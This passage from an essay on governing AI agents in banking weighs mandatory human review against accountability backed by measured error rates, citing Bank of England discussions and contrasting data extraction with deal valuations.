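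Critics of mandatory review say it can easily become a formality. The consultancy BCG blames automation bias, which sets in once a system's first outputs look clean. Agents also produce work faster than anyone can read it. At Bank of England (2026) round tables with British banks and insurers, several participants said that traditional validation couldn't continue in its current form as agents spread, and that trying to understand a model's inner workings was no longer fully effective. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar doubts about how long firms can keep a human in the loop.

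These firms have a financial interest in their view, since they would save money if regulators asked for less review. But some officials seem to share part of it. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought overall accountability might matter more than having a human in the loop.

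A senior manager can be accountable for an agent that extracts figures from filings even if no one reads each figure, provided the manager has good evidence of the agent's error rate and stops using the agent when that rate rises. The remaining disagreement is about when such evidence is good enough to replace human review.

AI agents could soon be good enough at data extraction for reviewers to concentrate on the figures that have a large effect on the result. The task repeats thousands of times, the right answers are in the filings, and the bank can test every new version of the agent on the same documents.

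An agent's reliability is much harder to measure on valuations for large deals. A bank does relatively few of them, each differs from the last, and the agent would change several times before the bank had checked the hundreds of drafts needed to measure it. The sale price doesn't settle whether a valuation was right, because a buyer can overpay and a sound forecast can turn out wrong. Measured reliability could justify checking a deal model's arithmetic less closely before it could justify doing the same for its discount rate.

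If a bank finds that its reviewers miss most planted errors, the critics are right about that bank's reviews. The bank should give its reviewers more time, better tools or different training, then test them again. Until the results improve, it shouldn't tell clients that a person has validated the work.
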